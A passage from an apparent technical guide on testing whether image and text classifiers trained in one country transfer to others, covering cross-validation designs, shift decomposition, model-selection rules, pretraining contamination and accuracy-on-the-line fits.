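The task also matters. Koh and colleagues suggest that drawing a box around each object would be a more demanding test than detecting whether it is present. Two American states are also more alike than most pairs of countries.

Their other counterexample uses records of New York police stops. The task was to predict, from what an officer could observe beforehand, whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold that caught 60% of all weapons, 22.4% of the people the model flagged in Manhattan were armed, compared with 7.5% in the Bronx. Koh and colleagues then trained a model on the same number of stops, all from the Bronx, and its figure there was 7.4%. Because local training did not help, they conclude that the outcome is harder to predict in the Bronx, perhaps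 because the records leave out something important.

The comparison is less informative about unseen places because the original model had already trained on stops in the Bronx. The share of flagged people who are armed also depends on how many of the people stopped are armed. If a larger share of the people stopped in the Bronx were unarmed, a smaller share of those flagged there would be armed, even if the model ranked people equally well in both boroughs.

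### Same, Other and All

Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *SOAK*, turn these comparisons into a routine that a team can run on every country in its data. The method, Same/Other/All cross-validation, first divides each country's examples into $K$ folds. For one country and one fold, it trains three models and tests them on that fold:

- *Same* trains on the country's other folds.
- *Other* trains on the remaining countries, leaving out their examples from that fold number.
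- *All* trains on both sets together.

It repeats this for every fold and country. With $S$ countries and $K$ folds, this takes $3SK$ training runs, or 930 for thirty-one countries and ten folds. Same is the test-to-test baseline, and All resembles the mixed control but has more training data than Same or Other. For a one-to-many test, the German team would replace Other with German data alone.

Hocking's slides *Same vs. other cross-validation in supervised machine learning* (2024) explain how to interpret the results. If the countries follow the same pattern, All should do best because it has the most data, followed by whichever of Same and Other has more. If the countries differ, Same should do best and Other much worse, with All in between. Hocking also repeats some runs with smaller training sets to see how much of a difference is due to training set size.

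His geographic examples all fit the second description. The data covered burned forest in four Canadian satellite images, trees in several areas around Flagstaff in Arizona, and riverbeds in the south-eastern United States. Adding training data from elsewhere raised the error by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points compared with local data alone. In one river, models trained on Other or All had an AUC below 0.5, so they ranked riverbed below other land more often than not. But two years of an American health survey were so alike that combining them changed the error by only 0.03 points.

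But Same can have an unfair advantage. The inputs for each point on a riverbed are averages over the surrounding area, so neighbouring points have nearly the same inputs. If the folds separate neighbours at random, Same trains on near-copies of its test data. The remedy is to keep nearby points in the same fold, which Hocking and colleagues' software allows.

Hocking and colleagues compare Same with Other, and Same with All, using a paired t-test over the folds. The test treats the folds as independent although their training sets overlap, so it can overstate the certainty of a difference. With only a few folds, it can also miss a real difference. The size of the difference and its range across folds are more informative than its statistical significance.

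#### Comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau et al., 2026) made essentially the same comparison with 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 from each of three countries. The classifiers decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was negative, neutral or positive. These results are for SetFit, a method designed for small training sets. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, and the numbers of comments follow from the five-fold design.

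| Training data | Comments available | Refers to gender? | Negative, neutral or positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country | 2,560 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| All three countries | 7,680 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The other two countries | 6,400 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

All three rows use the same test comments, so their difficulty can't explain the differences. Training-set size can't explain them either, because the local models had less than half as much training data as the transferred ones. Koch and colleagues conclude that the loss in performance comes from differences between the countries, which seems right.

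These results don't show which differences are responsible. Language is an obvious candidate, since Hindi appears in 46% of the Indian comments and Swahili in 51% of the Kenyan ones. The annotators also differed, because three people from each country labelled its comments. A local model can therefore learn their habits as well as the local slang. This probably matters more for the second question, which requires more judgement. The Nigerian annotators disagreed so much that 306 comments they recognised as referring to gender had no agreed answer to the second question.

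The sampling may also have favoured local training. Nearly half of the comments came from searches for listed local words, with up to 20 comments per word. A local model had therefore often trained on the same word that brought a test comment into the sample. The advantage of local training might be smaller on ordinary comments.

The large general-purpose model gpt-5.4 was a better substitute for local labels than labels from the other two countries were. Given only definitions of the categories, it scored 0.84 on the first question and 0.64 on the second.

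#### Survey selection in South Asia

The average loss was tiny in a study of 796,374 women by Mullick, Nourin and colleagues (2026), *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia*. The models did not predict violence. They predicted whether a national health survey had selected a woman for its questions about domestic violence. Leaving the test country out of training changed the AUC by an average of −0.0061, but the countries differed widely:

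| Country | Women | Local model | Transferred model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 724,115 | 0.920 | 0.837 | −0.082 |
| Afghanistan | 29,461 | 0.871 | 0.872 | +0.001 |
| Pakistan | 15,068 | 0.610 | 0.622 | +0.012 |
| Nepal | 14,845 | 0.633 | 0.648 | +0.015 |
| Myanmar | 12,885 | 0.643 | 0.667 | +0.024 |

The average is small because four slight gains offset more than half of India's large loss, and the remainder is divided among five countries. Training-set size could account for much of this pattern. India supplied 91% of the women, so a model for Nepal that trained on the other four countries had far more data than the local model. When India was the test country, at most 72,259 women remained for training. Mullick and colleagues would have to repeat the comparison with training sets of equal size to isolate the effect of changing country.

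The task also favours transfer. The surveys generally choose one eligible woman per household for these questions, so the number of eligible women in a household strongly predicts each woman's chance of selection in all five countries. In every country, the transferred model did worse than a local model that used only such features of the household and survey design, so apparently little more than the sampling rule transferred between countries.

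The Pakistani row is a good example of a difficult test country. Even a model trained in Pakistan scored only 0.610 there, while the transferred model scored 0.622. The shift therefore doesn't explain why the transferred model's score is about 0.30 lower than the 0.920 that a local model achieves in India.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Once a team knows how much harm the shift did, it will want to know whether the inputs or the right answers changed. Photographs of the unfamiliar kitchens should help if the inputs changed, but if the right answers changed, the team needs new labels even for kitchens that look German. The split by class described earlier can't distinguish the two kinds of shift, because both lower recall.

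Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE that compares the model's errors on inputs that occur in both places. Let $P$ be the German distribution and $Q$ the Kenyan one, with input densities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error on inputs $x$ in Germany, and $R_Q(x)$ its average error on the same inputs in Kenya. The method defines a shared distribution $S$, which gives weight only to inputs found in both countries:

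$$s(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The increase in error then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{familiar but harder inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{same inputs, new answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}.$$

Suppose there are only three kinds of kitchen, and the classifier's error is 10% in Germany and 30% in Kenya:

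| Kitchen | Share in Germany | Share in Kenya | Share in $S$ | Error in Germany | Error in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 75% | 25% | 60% | 6% | 10% |
| Plain | 25% | 25% | 40% | 22% | 26% |
| Outdoor | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 42% |

With the shared mix of kitchens, the error would be 12.4% at the German rates and 16.4% at the Kenyan rates. The first part is 2.4 points, because the shared mix has more plain kitchens, which are harder. The second is 4 points, because the classifier makes more mistakes in Kenya on the same kinds of kitchen. The remaining 13.6 points come from moving to the Kenyan mix, mostly because of the outdoor kitchens.

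Because real photographs don't come sorted into three kinds, DISDE trains a second classifier to predict which country an input comes from. If the team trains this classifier on equal numbers of photographs from each country, and $\pi(x)$ is its estimated probability that a photograph is Kenyan, then weighting each German photograph by $\pi(x)$ and each Kenyan one by $1-\pi(x)$ makes both samples resemble $S$. The team needs labels from Kenya to measure the errors there, but it doesn't have to retrain the original model.

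Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of analysis to tables of personal and other records in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced a collection of test cases called WhyShift. Several cases use American census data. In one, a model trained to predict incomes in California is tested in Puerto Rico. Across five datasets, they found that the most common kind of shift was a change in the relation between inputs and answers. Much research on shifts assumes instead that only the inputs change.

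The finding may not carry over to photographs. A census record contains only a few facts about a person, and a change in anything it omits can look like a change in the relation. Suppose fluency in English affects pay but the records omit it. Two people with identical records, one in California and one in Puerto Rico, may then have different chances of a high income, even though the difference would disappear if the records included fluency. In DISDE, "same inputs" means only that the recorded inputs match. Careless labelling in the test country would also raise the second part, without any change in the correct answers.

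Lack of overlap is a harder problem, and it is likely to be worse between countries than between American states, whose residents fill in the same census form. The example has no German outdoor kitchens, so nobody can say what the classifier's error on them would have been with German labels. The 13.6 points could include some changed answers as well as unfamiliar inputs. If sockets, packaging or cameras let the second classifier identify the country of almost every photograph, nearly all the weights will be close to zero, and the estimate of the second part will depend on a handful of unusual photographs. The team can look for overlap in broader features instead, such as the type of stove, but then two photographs may count as the same input when they differ in ways that matter to the model.

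## Keeping the test countries unseen during tuning and pretraining

All of these comparisons assume that the German classifier learned nothing from the countries in its final test. That assumption can fail if the team looks at scores from Kenya while deciding which version to keep, or if it starts from a network pretrained on Kenyan pictures.

### Choosing which version to keep

Developers have to choose many things besides the training data, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the network and which of the copies saved during training (checkpoints) to keep. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that these choices are part of the learning problem, and that a training method without a rule for making them is incomplete. They also built DomainBed, a software package that compares training methods under three such rules. For the German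 team, the rules would look like this:

| Selection rule | Photographs used to compare versions | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-country validation | Other German homes | The test countries resemble Germany |
| Separate validation countries | The six foreign countries set aside for validation | The six and the test countries come from one wider pool of countries |
| Oracle selection | The test countries themselves | Labels will be available wherever the model is used |

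Validating on the training countries can lead a team to choose the wrong version of a model. Suppose one version of the kettle classifier relies on white tiles and scores 90% in Germany, while another relies on the object's shape and scores 85%. The team would keep the first, even though it would fail in a country where the link between white tiles and kettles reverses. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) uses this argument to defend oracle selection, and adds that labelling a few test examples is usually feasible. It may be, but a team that can label a few Kenyan photographs can also train on them, and then Kenya is no longer unseen.

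Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark, but they allow it for exploring an unfinished method if researchers label the results as oracle results and limit access to the test data. In DomainBed, each method can be evaluated on the test domain twenty times, once for each combination of settings, and cannot use these evaluations to decide when to stop training. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, reports oracle results alongside its main ones, with a warning that the oracle results are optimistic.

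Using different selection rules for different methods can make one method look better than it is. IRM, one of the methods in DomainBed, is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. Averaged over seven image collections, IRM scored 66.0% with training-domain validation, and ordinary training scored 67.0%. With oracle selection, IRM scored 69.2% and ordinary training 68.9%. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domains but tuned ordinary training on the training domains would report a gain of 2.2 points for IRM, nearly all of it due to the selection rule.

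### How repeated selection inflates the final score

Suppose that the German team has several versions, all with the same average accuracy of 70% across the world. In any one country, a version's measured score typically lands about 3 points above or below this average, partly because the version happens to suit that country and partly through luck in the photographs. If the team tries $m$ versions on the same $K$ test countries and reports the best average, it will overstate that version's worldwide accuracy by roughly

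$$c_m \cdot \frac{3}{\sqrt{K}}$$

points, where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Versions tried | One test country | Six test countries | Twenty-four test countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

So a team that tries twenty versions on Kenya alone would report about 75.6% for a model whose real average is 70%. This calculation assumes the deviations are independent, but real versions of a model share many strengths and weaknesses, which makes the excess smaller. Some versions are also better than others, so part of the improvement is real.

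Testing on new photographs from the country used for tuning removes only some of the inflation in a model's score. DomainBed's oracle rule uses a fifth of the test domain's examples to choose the settings and the rest to score the model, so the score doesn't reward settings that happened to suit the particular pictures used to choose them. But the chosen model may still suit that domain better than it would suit another. With ordinary training, average accuracy was about 2 points higher under the oracle rule than when settings were chosen with validation data from the training domains. Most of the gain came from two of the seven datasets. One was Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. It contains wildlife pictures from four camera locations and is the closest of the seven to a split by place.

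Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how the excess depends on the number of test domains. They used *NICO++*, with its pictures in different settings, and DomainNet, which contains pictures in different styles, such as sketches and paintings. In each case they trained on three domains and tested on the other three. They then compared the accuracy of the settings that did best on the test data with the accuracy of those that did best on validation data from the training domains. These are the differences in percentage points:

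| Test domains | Chosen on one at a time | Chosen on two together | Chosen on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NICO++*: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| *NICO++*: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The formula above predicts a fall of 29% with two domains and 42% with three. Three of the four rows come fairly close to this, but the fall is faster in the *NICO++* row with autumn and rock. Even the largest difference is small, but so are the differences between training methods. In DomainBed, for example, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any one selection rule.

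Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains. The German team already does this with its twenty-four countries. Leave-one-country-out, by contrast, lets a team choose different settings for each test country, which it could not do with a single product sold in all of them.

Test results can also leak in less direct ways. Yu and colleagues point out that developers may narrow the range of settings they search after learning what works on the test data. An automatic procedure then chooses within that range using only training-domain validation, so the leak doesn't show in the write-up. A developer may also pick a network design because earlier papers reported good results with it on the same test countries. Nobody can avoid this entirely with a public dataset, so a few countries that nobody has tested on before are especially valuable.

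### The disagreement between DomainBed and WILDS

If the team doesn't use the test countries for tuning, it still has to choose whether to validate on German data or on data from the six validation countries. The recommendations published with the two best-known benchmarks differ on this.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested the second option with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. For each combination of settings, they trained one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and averaged the accuracies on the omitted domains. They then retrained a model with the best settings on all the training domains. Across 45,900 trained networks, this method did worse than validating on the training domains. For ordinary training, average accuracy on the test domains was 63.8% with this method and 67.0% with training-domain validation.

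Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits tinted so that colour predicts the label strongly in two domains and in the opposite direction in the third. Leaving out one domain for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. Accuracy on this collection was 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 52.0% with training-domain validation. The averages over the other six collections were 68.7% and 69.5%. Accuracy was still lower with leave-one-domain-out validation on five of those six, but the difference was more than about a point only on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

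Koh and colleagues, in the *WILDS* benchmark, chose versions using separate validation domains and found this to be as good or slightly better. These are the scores on unseen test domains, in each dataset's own measure:

| Task | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on separate domains |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| Land use, later years | 31.9 | 32.8 |
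| Household wealth, new countries | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Product reviews, new users | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Code completion, new projects | 67.9 | 67.9 |

The only large difference is for tumours, where scores varied by about 5 or 6 points between training runs and there was only one test hospital. That difference also came with a drop in accuracy in the training hospitals, from 98.7% to 93.2%. The choice made no difference on the only dataset split by country.

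Koh and colleagues suggest several explanations for the disagreement. Their datasets tend to have many more domains than DomainBed's, whose few domains can be as different as cartoons and photographs, so a validation domain is more likely to resemble the test domain in *WILDS*. They also mention differences in procedure, one of which probably matters. With four domains, DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule means choosing settings for models trained on two domains, then using them to train a model on three. Koh and colleagues choose among finished models and don't retrain.

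Their comparison also doesn't account for the training data lost by holding out separate validation domains. Both selection rules used the same training set, although a team that validates on its training domains could have added the other validation domains to that set. For a team that wants the best possible model, the extra data may help more than better selection. Adding it isn't an option for a one-to-many test, because the model would no longer be trained in one country.

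Later results don't settle which validation data to use for choosing models. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether models can recognise new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a blue cube after training on blue balls and red cubes. Validation on familiar combinations usually selected better models than validation on a combination held out from training, though it remained 9.26% short of oracle selection on average. The held-out validation data contained only one combination, which is like choosing a worldwide model by its score in Austria. Yu and colleagues use training-domain validation in their comparisons to prevent leakage, but say that it may not be the best guide.

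Separate validation countries seem most useful when there are several and they differ from the training country in much the same ways as the test countries do. If there are only one or two, they can easily mislead, so the German validation set is probably safer for choosing between similar versions. The team can still use the foreign scores to reject a version that fails badly abroad.

### The choice of metric

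The best checkpoint also depends on which score the team tracks. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) retrained the standard models on two of the *WILDS* datasets and saved the best checkpoint for each measure. For the wildlife pictures, the measures were accuracy and F1 averaged over species, and both checkpoints came from the same training runs. On the validation cameras, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy had 66.6% accuracy and 36.6% F1, while the one with the highest F1 had 64.1% accuracy and 38.3% F1.

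The German team would face the same choice between average accuracy across countries and accuracy in the worst country. If it cares about the worst country, it should choose the checkpoint by accuracy there, although the minimum over six countries is noisier than the average.

Gains on validation domains may not carry over to test domains. On the test cameras, the checkpoint chosen for accuracy was 68.6% accurate and the one chosen for F1 was 69.0% accurate, so the first had lost its 2.5-point advantage from the validation cameras. Irie and colleagues explain that the validation and test cameras are also out-of-distribution relative to each other. In the land-use data, the checkpoint they chose by worst-region accuracy beat the original *WILDS* baseline by 1.3 points on validation data but trailed it by 0.9 points on test data.

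They also found that the land-use baseline was poorly tuned. Processing 20 pictures at a time instead of 64 raised its test accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 34.4%. With a higher learning rate and more frequent checks for the best checkpoint, it reached 34.8%. Fish, a method designed for distribution shift, had scored 34.6%. A new method can therefore appear to transfer better just because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

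### Validation countries for a one-country model

A team with one training country has to get its validation countries from somewhere, and every source has a cost.

The most direct option is to set aside some of the foreign countries for tuning, as the German team did. This makes the average only slightly less precise when there are many countries. If accuracy varies between countries with a standard deviation of 8 points, going from thirty test countries to twenty-four raises the standard error of the average only from 1.5 points to 1.6, but going from five to three raises it from 3.6 to 4.6. The team also has to pay for labels in the validation countries. It should describe the result as "trained in Germany, tuned on six other countries", because labels from those six countries affected which version of the network it kept, even though the network wasn't trained on their photographs.

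When there are only a few foreign countries, the team can rotate them. With five, for example, it chooses a version using four countries, scores it in the fifth, and repeats this until each country has been the test country once. No country then affects the choice of the version tested in it. But the five scores may come from five different versions, so they measure how well the selection procedure works rather than how well one finished model performs. If the team changes the procedure after seeing the scores, it also can't report them as a test on unseen countries.

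The team could instead hold out German images from one region, one type of housing or a cheaper camera. This requires no foreign data, but the differences within Germany are smaller than those between Germany and Kenya. The test would expose a classifier that relies on features of Bavarian kitchens, but it would miss one that relies on electric hobs, because those are common throughout Germany.

*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) makes artificial validation data by altering pictures from the training source. When the researchers compared six approaches to training on a single source, they selected better models by validating on the altered pictures than by ordinary validation. This is likely to help most when foreign pictures differ in brightness, sharpness or colour. The alterations can't reproduce differences in the objects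 themselves, such as a gas ring in place of an electric hob.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another proposal, to choose settings by their performance across the domains of a different dataset. The German team might, for instance, find the settings that work best on photographs of shopfronts from many countries, then use them for household objects. That would keep all thirty foreign countries for the test, but it only works if the two problems are similar enough.

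### What "trained in one country" leaves out

Keeping the test countries out of tuning isn't enough if the network has already been trained on data from them. Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on a very large collection (*pretraining*) and then continue training it on their own data (*fine-tuning*). "Trained in Germany" may describe only the fine-tuning. The pretraining data could include web pictures from nearly every country, satellite archives that cover all land, or text written by people in the test countries.

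Whether a test country is unseen depends partly on the base model's pretraining data. The anaemia study used TabPFN, which was pretrained only on artificial tables, so its pretraining included no data on children from any of the countries. The gpt-5.4 model that classified comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria may well have been trained on a great deal of text from all three, so its good scores there can't show that a model transfers from one country to another.

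*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes *sample contamination*, where the training data contain the test examples or copies of them, from *domain contamination*, where the training data contain different examples with the same important characteristics. For a test on photographs of Kenyan kitchens, sample contamination would mean that the base model had been trained on the test photographs, and domain contamination that it had been trained on photographs of other Kenyan kitchens. Removing duplicates deals only with sample contamination.

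Yu and colleagues looked for signs of exposure in networks pretrained on ImageNet. They compared two ways of fine-tuning. One changes the whole network, while the other, called linear probing, changes only its last layer and so depends more on what pretraining taught the network. They also measured how far each test domain was from ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between two collections of pictures based on features that a trained network extracts from them. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

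| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| PACS, photographs | 104 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

On photographs, which resemble ImageNet, fine-tuning only the last layer worked as well as or better than fine-tuning the whole network, but on sketches it did far worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the photographs comes mostly from pretraining and is weak evidence of how well a model generalises from the training domains. The pattern in the table fits this conclusion, although they acknowledge that fine-tuning the whole network can also damage useful pretrained features.

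They recommend that researchers comparing training methods either train from random starting values or use self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from pictures without category labels. On Office-Home, a network pretrained this way scored 57.3% when they fine-tuned all of it and 43.4% when they changed only the last layer (linear probing). Linear probing no longer had an advantage, which they take as a sign of less leakage.

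It may instead mean that self-supervised features are harder for a single last layer to use. Self-supervised pretraining also still uses the pictures, so a base model trained on thousands of unlabeled pictures of Kenyan kitchens may have learned what they look like. This recommendation therefore helps less with a test by country than with a comparison of training methods.

Changing the pretraining altered the ranking of ten training methods. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, and with two test domains at a time on the larger collections, RSC rose from seventh to second place and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD stayed first throughout. The self-supervised rankings were also closer to those from training without any pretraining. Their rank correlations were about 0.6, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary ranking. But many of the methods are nearly tied. With a vision transformer, a newer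 kind of network, only 0.4 percentage points separated second place from seventh, so changes in rank within that group mean little.

### Do high scores reflect earlier exposure?

The most direct test is to take the suspected data out of pretraining and see whether the score drops. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* did this for CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and had done surprisingly well on drawings and other renditions of objects. The researchers used a classifier to sort web pictures into 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. When they trained CLIP on the natural images alone, it did much worse on renditions. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), its performance fell to about the level of models trained only on ImageNet.

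For countries, the equivalent would be to delete every picture from the test countries and repeat the pretraining, which most teams can't afford. The drop might be smaller than for drawings, because a Kenyan kitchen has more in common with a German one than a sketch has with a photograph.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* also suggests a much easier test. On the datasets least like the training data, every method that fine-tuned all of CLIP did worse than the original CLIP. Because fine-tuning did harm on balance, the fine-tuned models' scores on those datasets can't be credited to what they learned from it. The German team can run the same comparison by testing its base model in Kenya before and after the German training.

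*CausalArena* (2026) separates exposure from difficulty in another field, causal discovery, where a program works out from data which variables affect which. For each pretrained model, the benchmark divides its artificial test problems into types that the model's documented pretraining covered and types that it didn't. It compares the model's score in each group with the average score of four older methods that have no pretraining. If the uncovered problems are simply harder, the older methods should do worse on them too. Coverage in pretraining helped, but the model's design and the balance of its pretraining data also mattered.

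A team could copy this design if it knew roughly how many pictures from each country were in the pretraining data. It would train a second network on the German photographs alone, starting from random values, and calculate how much better the pretrained classifier does in each test country. A larger advantage in countries with many pretraining pictures would suggest that exposure helped, but wouldn't prove it, since those countries may also be richer and have homes more like those pictured on the web. Exposure doesn't guarantee a good score, since Kalluri and colleagues found a gap between the United States and Asia even in networks pretrained on huge web collections.

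### Two ways to read the same score

Suppose a base model scores 66% in Kenya before any training on German photographs and 70% after training on 50,000 of them. A network trained on the same photographs from random weights scores 45%. The German photographs added only 4 points to the base model, which may have scored well already because it had seen Kenyan homes before. The 70% is therefore poor evidence that German photographs can teach a network to recognise objects in Kenyan homes. The 45% is better evidence of how well learning from one country transfers to another, although 50,000 photographs may be too few to train a good network from random weights.

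A company that plans to sell the classifier in Kenya instead needs to know how accurate the model will be there. The model it ships includes the pretraining, so 70% may be a good estimate. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that developers who only want higher test performance should use the strongest pretrained weights available.

This second reading has limits. If the base model was trained on the test photographs themselves, especially with their labels, the score will be higher than the model would get on new photographs from the same homes and neighbourhoods, so it will be wrong for the company too. The score also depends on the base model, so the company has to repeat the test if it switches to another. And 70% in Kenya may be too optimistic for Chad, which probably has far fewer pictures on the web, even if homes in the two countries look equally unlike German ones.

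### Practical checks

Most of the precautions are cheap if the team takes them early:

- Before training, write down the test countries, the main metric and the rule for choosing a version. Ask someone outside the team to keep the test labels.
- Record every occasion on which anyone sees a score from a test country, and report how many versions the team had scored there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also suggest adding a little random noise to each score before developers see it, which makes it harder to tune to small differences.
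- Give every method in a comparison the same selection rule and the same number of attempts. Report any oracle result separately.
- Name the base model and say what its developers have disclosed about its training data. If the data are public, search them for the test photographs and near copies. Photographs taken after the data were collected can't be among them, but older pictures of the same country can.
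- Test the base model in each country before fine-tuning, or with only its last layer retrained if it can't do the task otherwise. If there is enough data, also train a network from random values.
- Keep two or three countries in reserve and score them once, after everything else is final. If their accuracy is well below that of the other test countries, the earlier scores may be inflated, although with so few countries the reserve may simply be harder.

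## What validation accuracy can still predict

Until the team opens the data from its twenty-four test countries, most of what it knows about the classifier comes from the German validation set. Accuracy on that set could predict accuracy abroad, so that 90% in Germany would mean about 90% in Kenya. It could also predict how models rank, so that the version that does best in Germany would also do best in Kenya. Validation accuracy is often far higher than accuracy abroad, as shown in earlier sections, but it can still rank models correctly, which is all the team needs to choose between two versions.

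### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution, then plotted the two against each other. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line.

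The line is much straighter after a change of scale. Percentages are awkward here because they stop at 100, so a gain of 5 points removes a tenth of the errors at 50% but five-sixths of them at 94%. The probit scale avoids the ceiling. It takes a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replaces an accuracy by the point on the curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. If $\Phi^{-1}$ stands for this conversion, the line is

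$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{abroad}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{home}}) + b.$$

Suppose that for Germany and Kenya the slope $a$ is 0.8 and the intercept $b$ is −0.5. A version with 90% accuracy in Germany has a probit score of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.53, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 70% in Kenya.

| Accuracy in Germany | Probit score | Predicted probit score in Kenya | Predicted accuracy in Kenya |
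|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.17 | 57% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 79% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.14 | 87% |

The German score is far too high as a forecast for Kenya, but it ranks the four versions correctly. It's less clear whether the better versions are also more robust. The gap between the countries shrinks from 20 percentage points in the second row to 16 in the third, but on the probit scale it grows from 0.76 to 0.83.

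To draw this line, the team needs labelled Kenyan photographs and several versions of the model to score on them. It can then predict a new version's Kenyan accuracy from its German score alone, but it needs a separate line for each country.

These are some of the fits that Miller and colleagues report, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

| Training data and shift | Models | $R^2$ |
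|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object), new collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, new collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife pictures, new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife pictures, new cameras, models trained from random values | 63 | 0.536 |

None of these is a test on countries missing from the training data. The wildlife pictures come closest, and they have the weakest fits. The pretrained wildlife models also follow a different line from the others, so one line may not fit all the versions a team compares if they are built on different base models.

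Longer training, different settings and more training data moved models along the line but not off it. If the same is true of household objects, adding German photographs to the training data will improve accuracy in Kenya, but slowly. With the slope and intercept above, the classifier would need 98.7% accuracy in Germany to reach 90% in Kenya.

### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a candidate theory based on bell-shaped data, and a simple case gives the idea. Suppose there are two equally common classes, whose inputs scatter around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has the accuracy

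$$A_{\text{home}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose that abroad the two centres lie closer together, at $\alpha\mu$ and $-\alpha\mu$, and the spread is $\gamma\sigma$. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{abroad}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{home}}).$$

The slope doesn't depend on $w$, so every linear classifier lies on the same line. But this holds only if the spread changes equally in all directions. If some features become noisier abroad and others don't, the classifiers that use the noisy ones lose more accuracy, and the points no longer fall on one line.

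Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each kind of model over ten training runs, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

### A good fit can still misorder close competitors

A high $R^2$ partly results from including very bad models. Suppose about two-thirds of the team's models score between 51% and 85% in Kenya, a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. If they scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05, $R^2$ is 0.99.

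If two versions score 90% and 91% in Germany, the line predicts a gap of 0.047 between them in Kenya, but the difference between their deviations from the line has a standard deviation of 0.071. The version that is better in Germany will therefore be better in Kenya only about three times in four. If the scores were 90% and 95%, the better version in Germany would almost always be better in Kenya too.

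Teams mostly choose between versions with similar scores, so the line helps them less than its $R^2$ suggests. In the anaemia study, for example, the four models had average AUCs within about 0.02 of one another in the training countries, and their order changed when the test country was missing from training.

### When a better validation score predicts worse accuracy abroad

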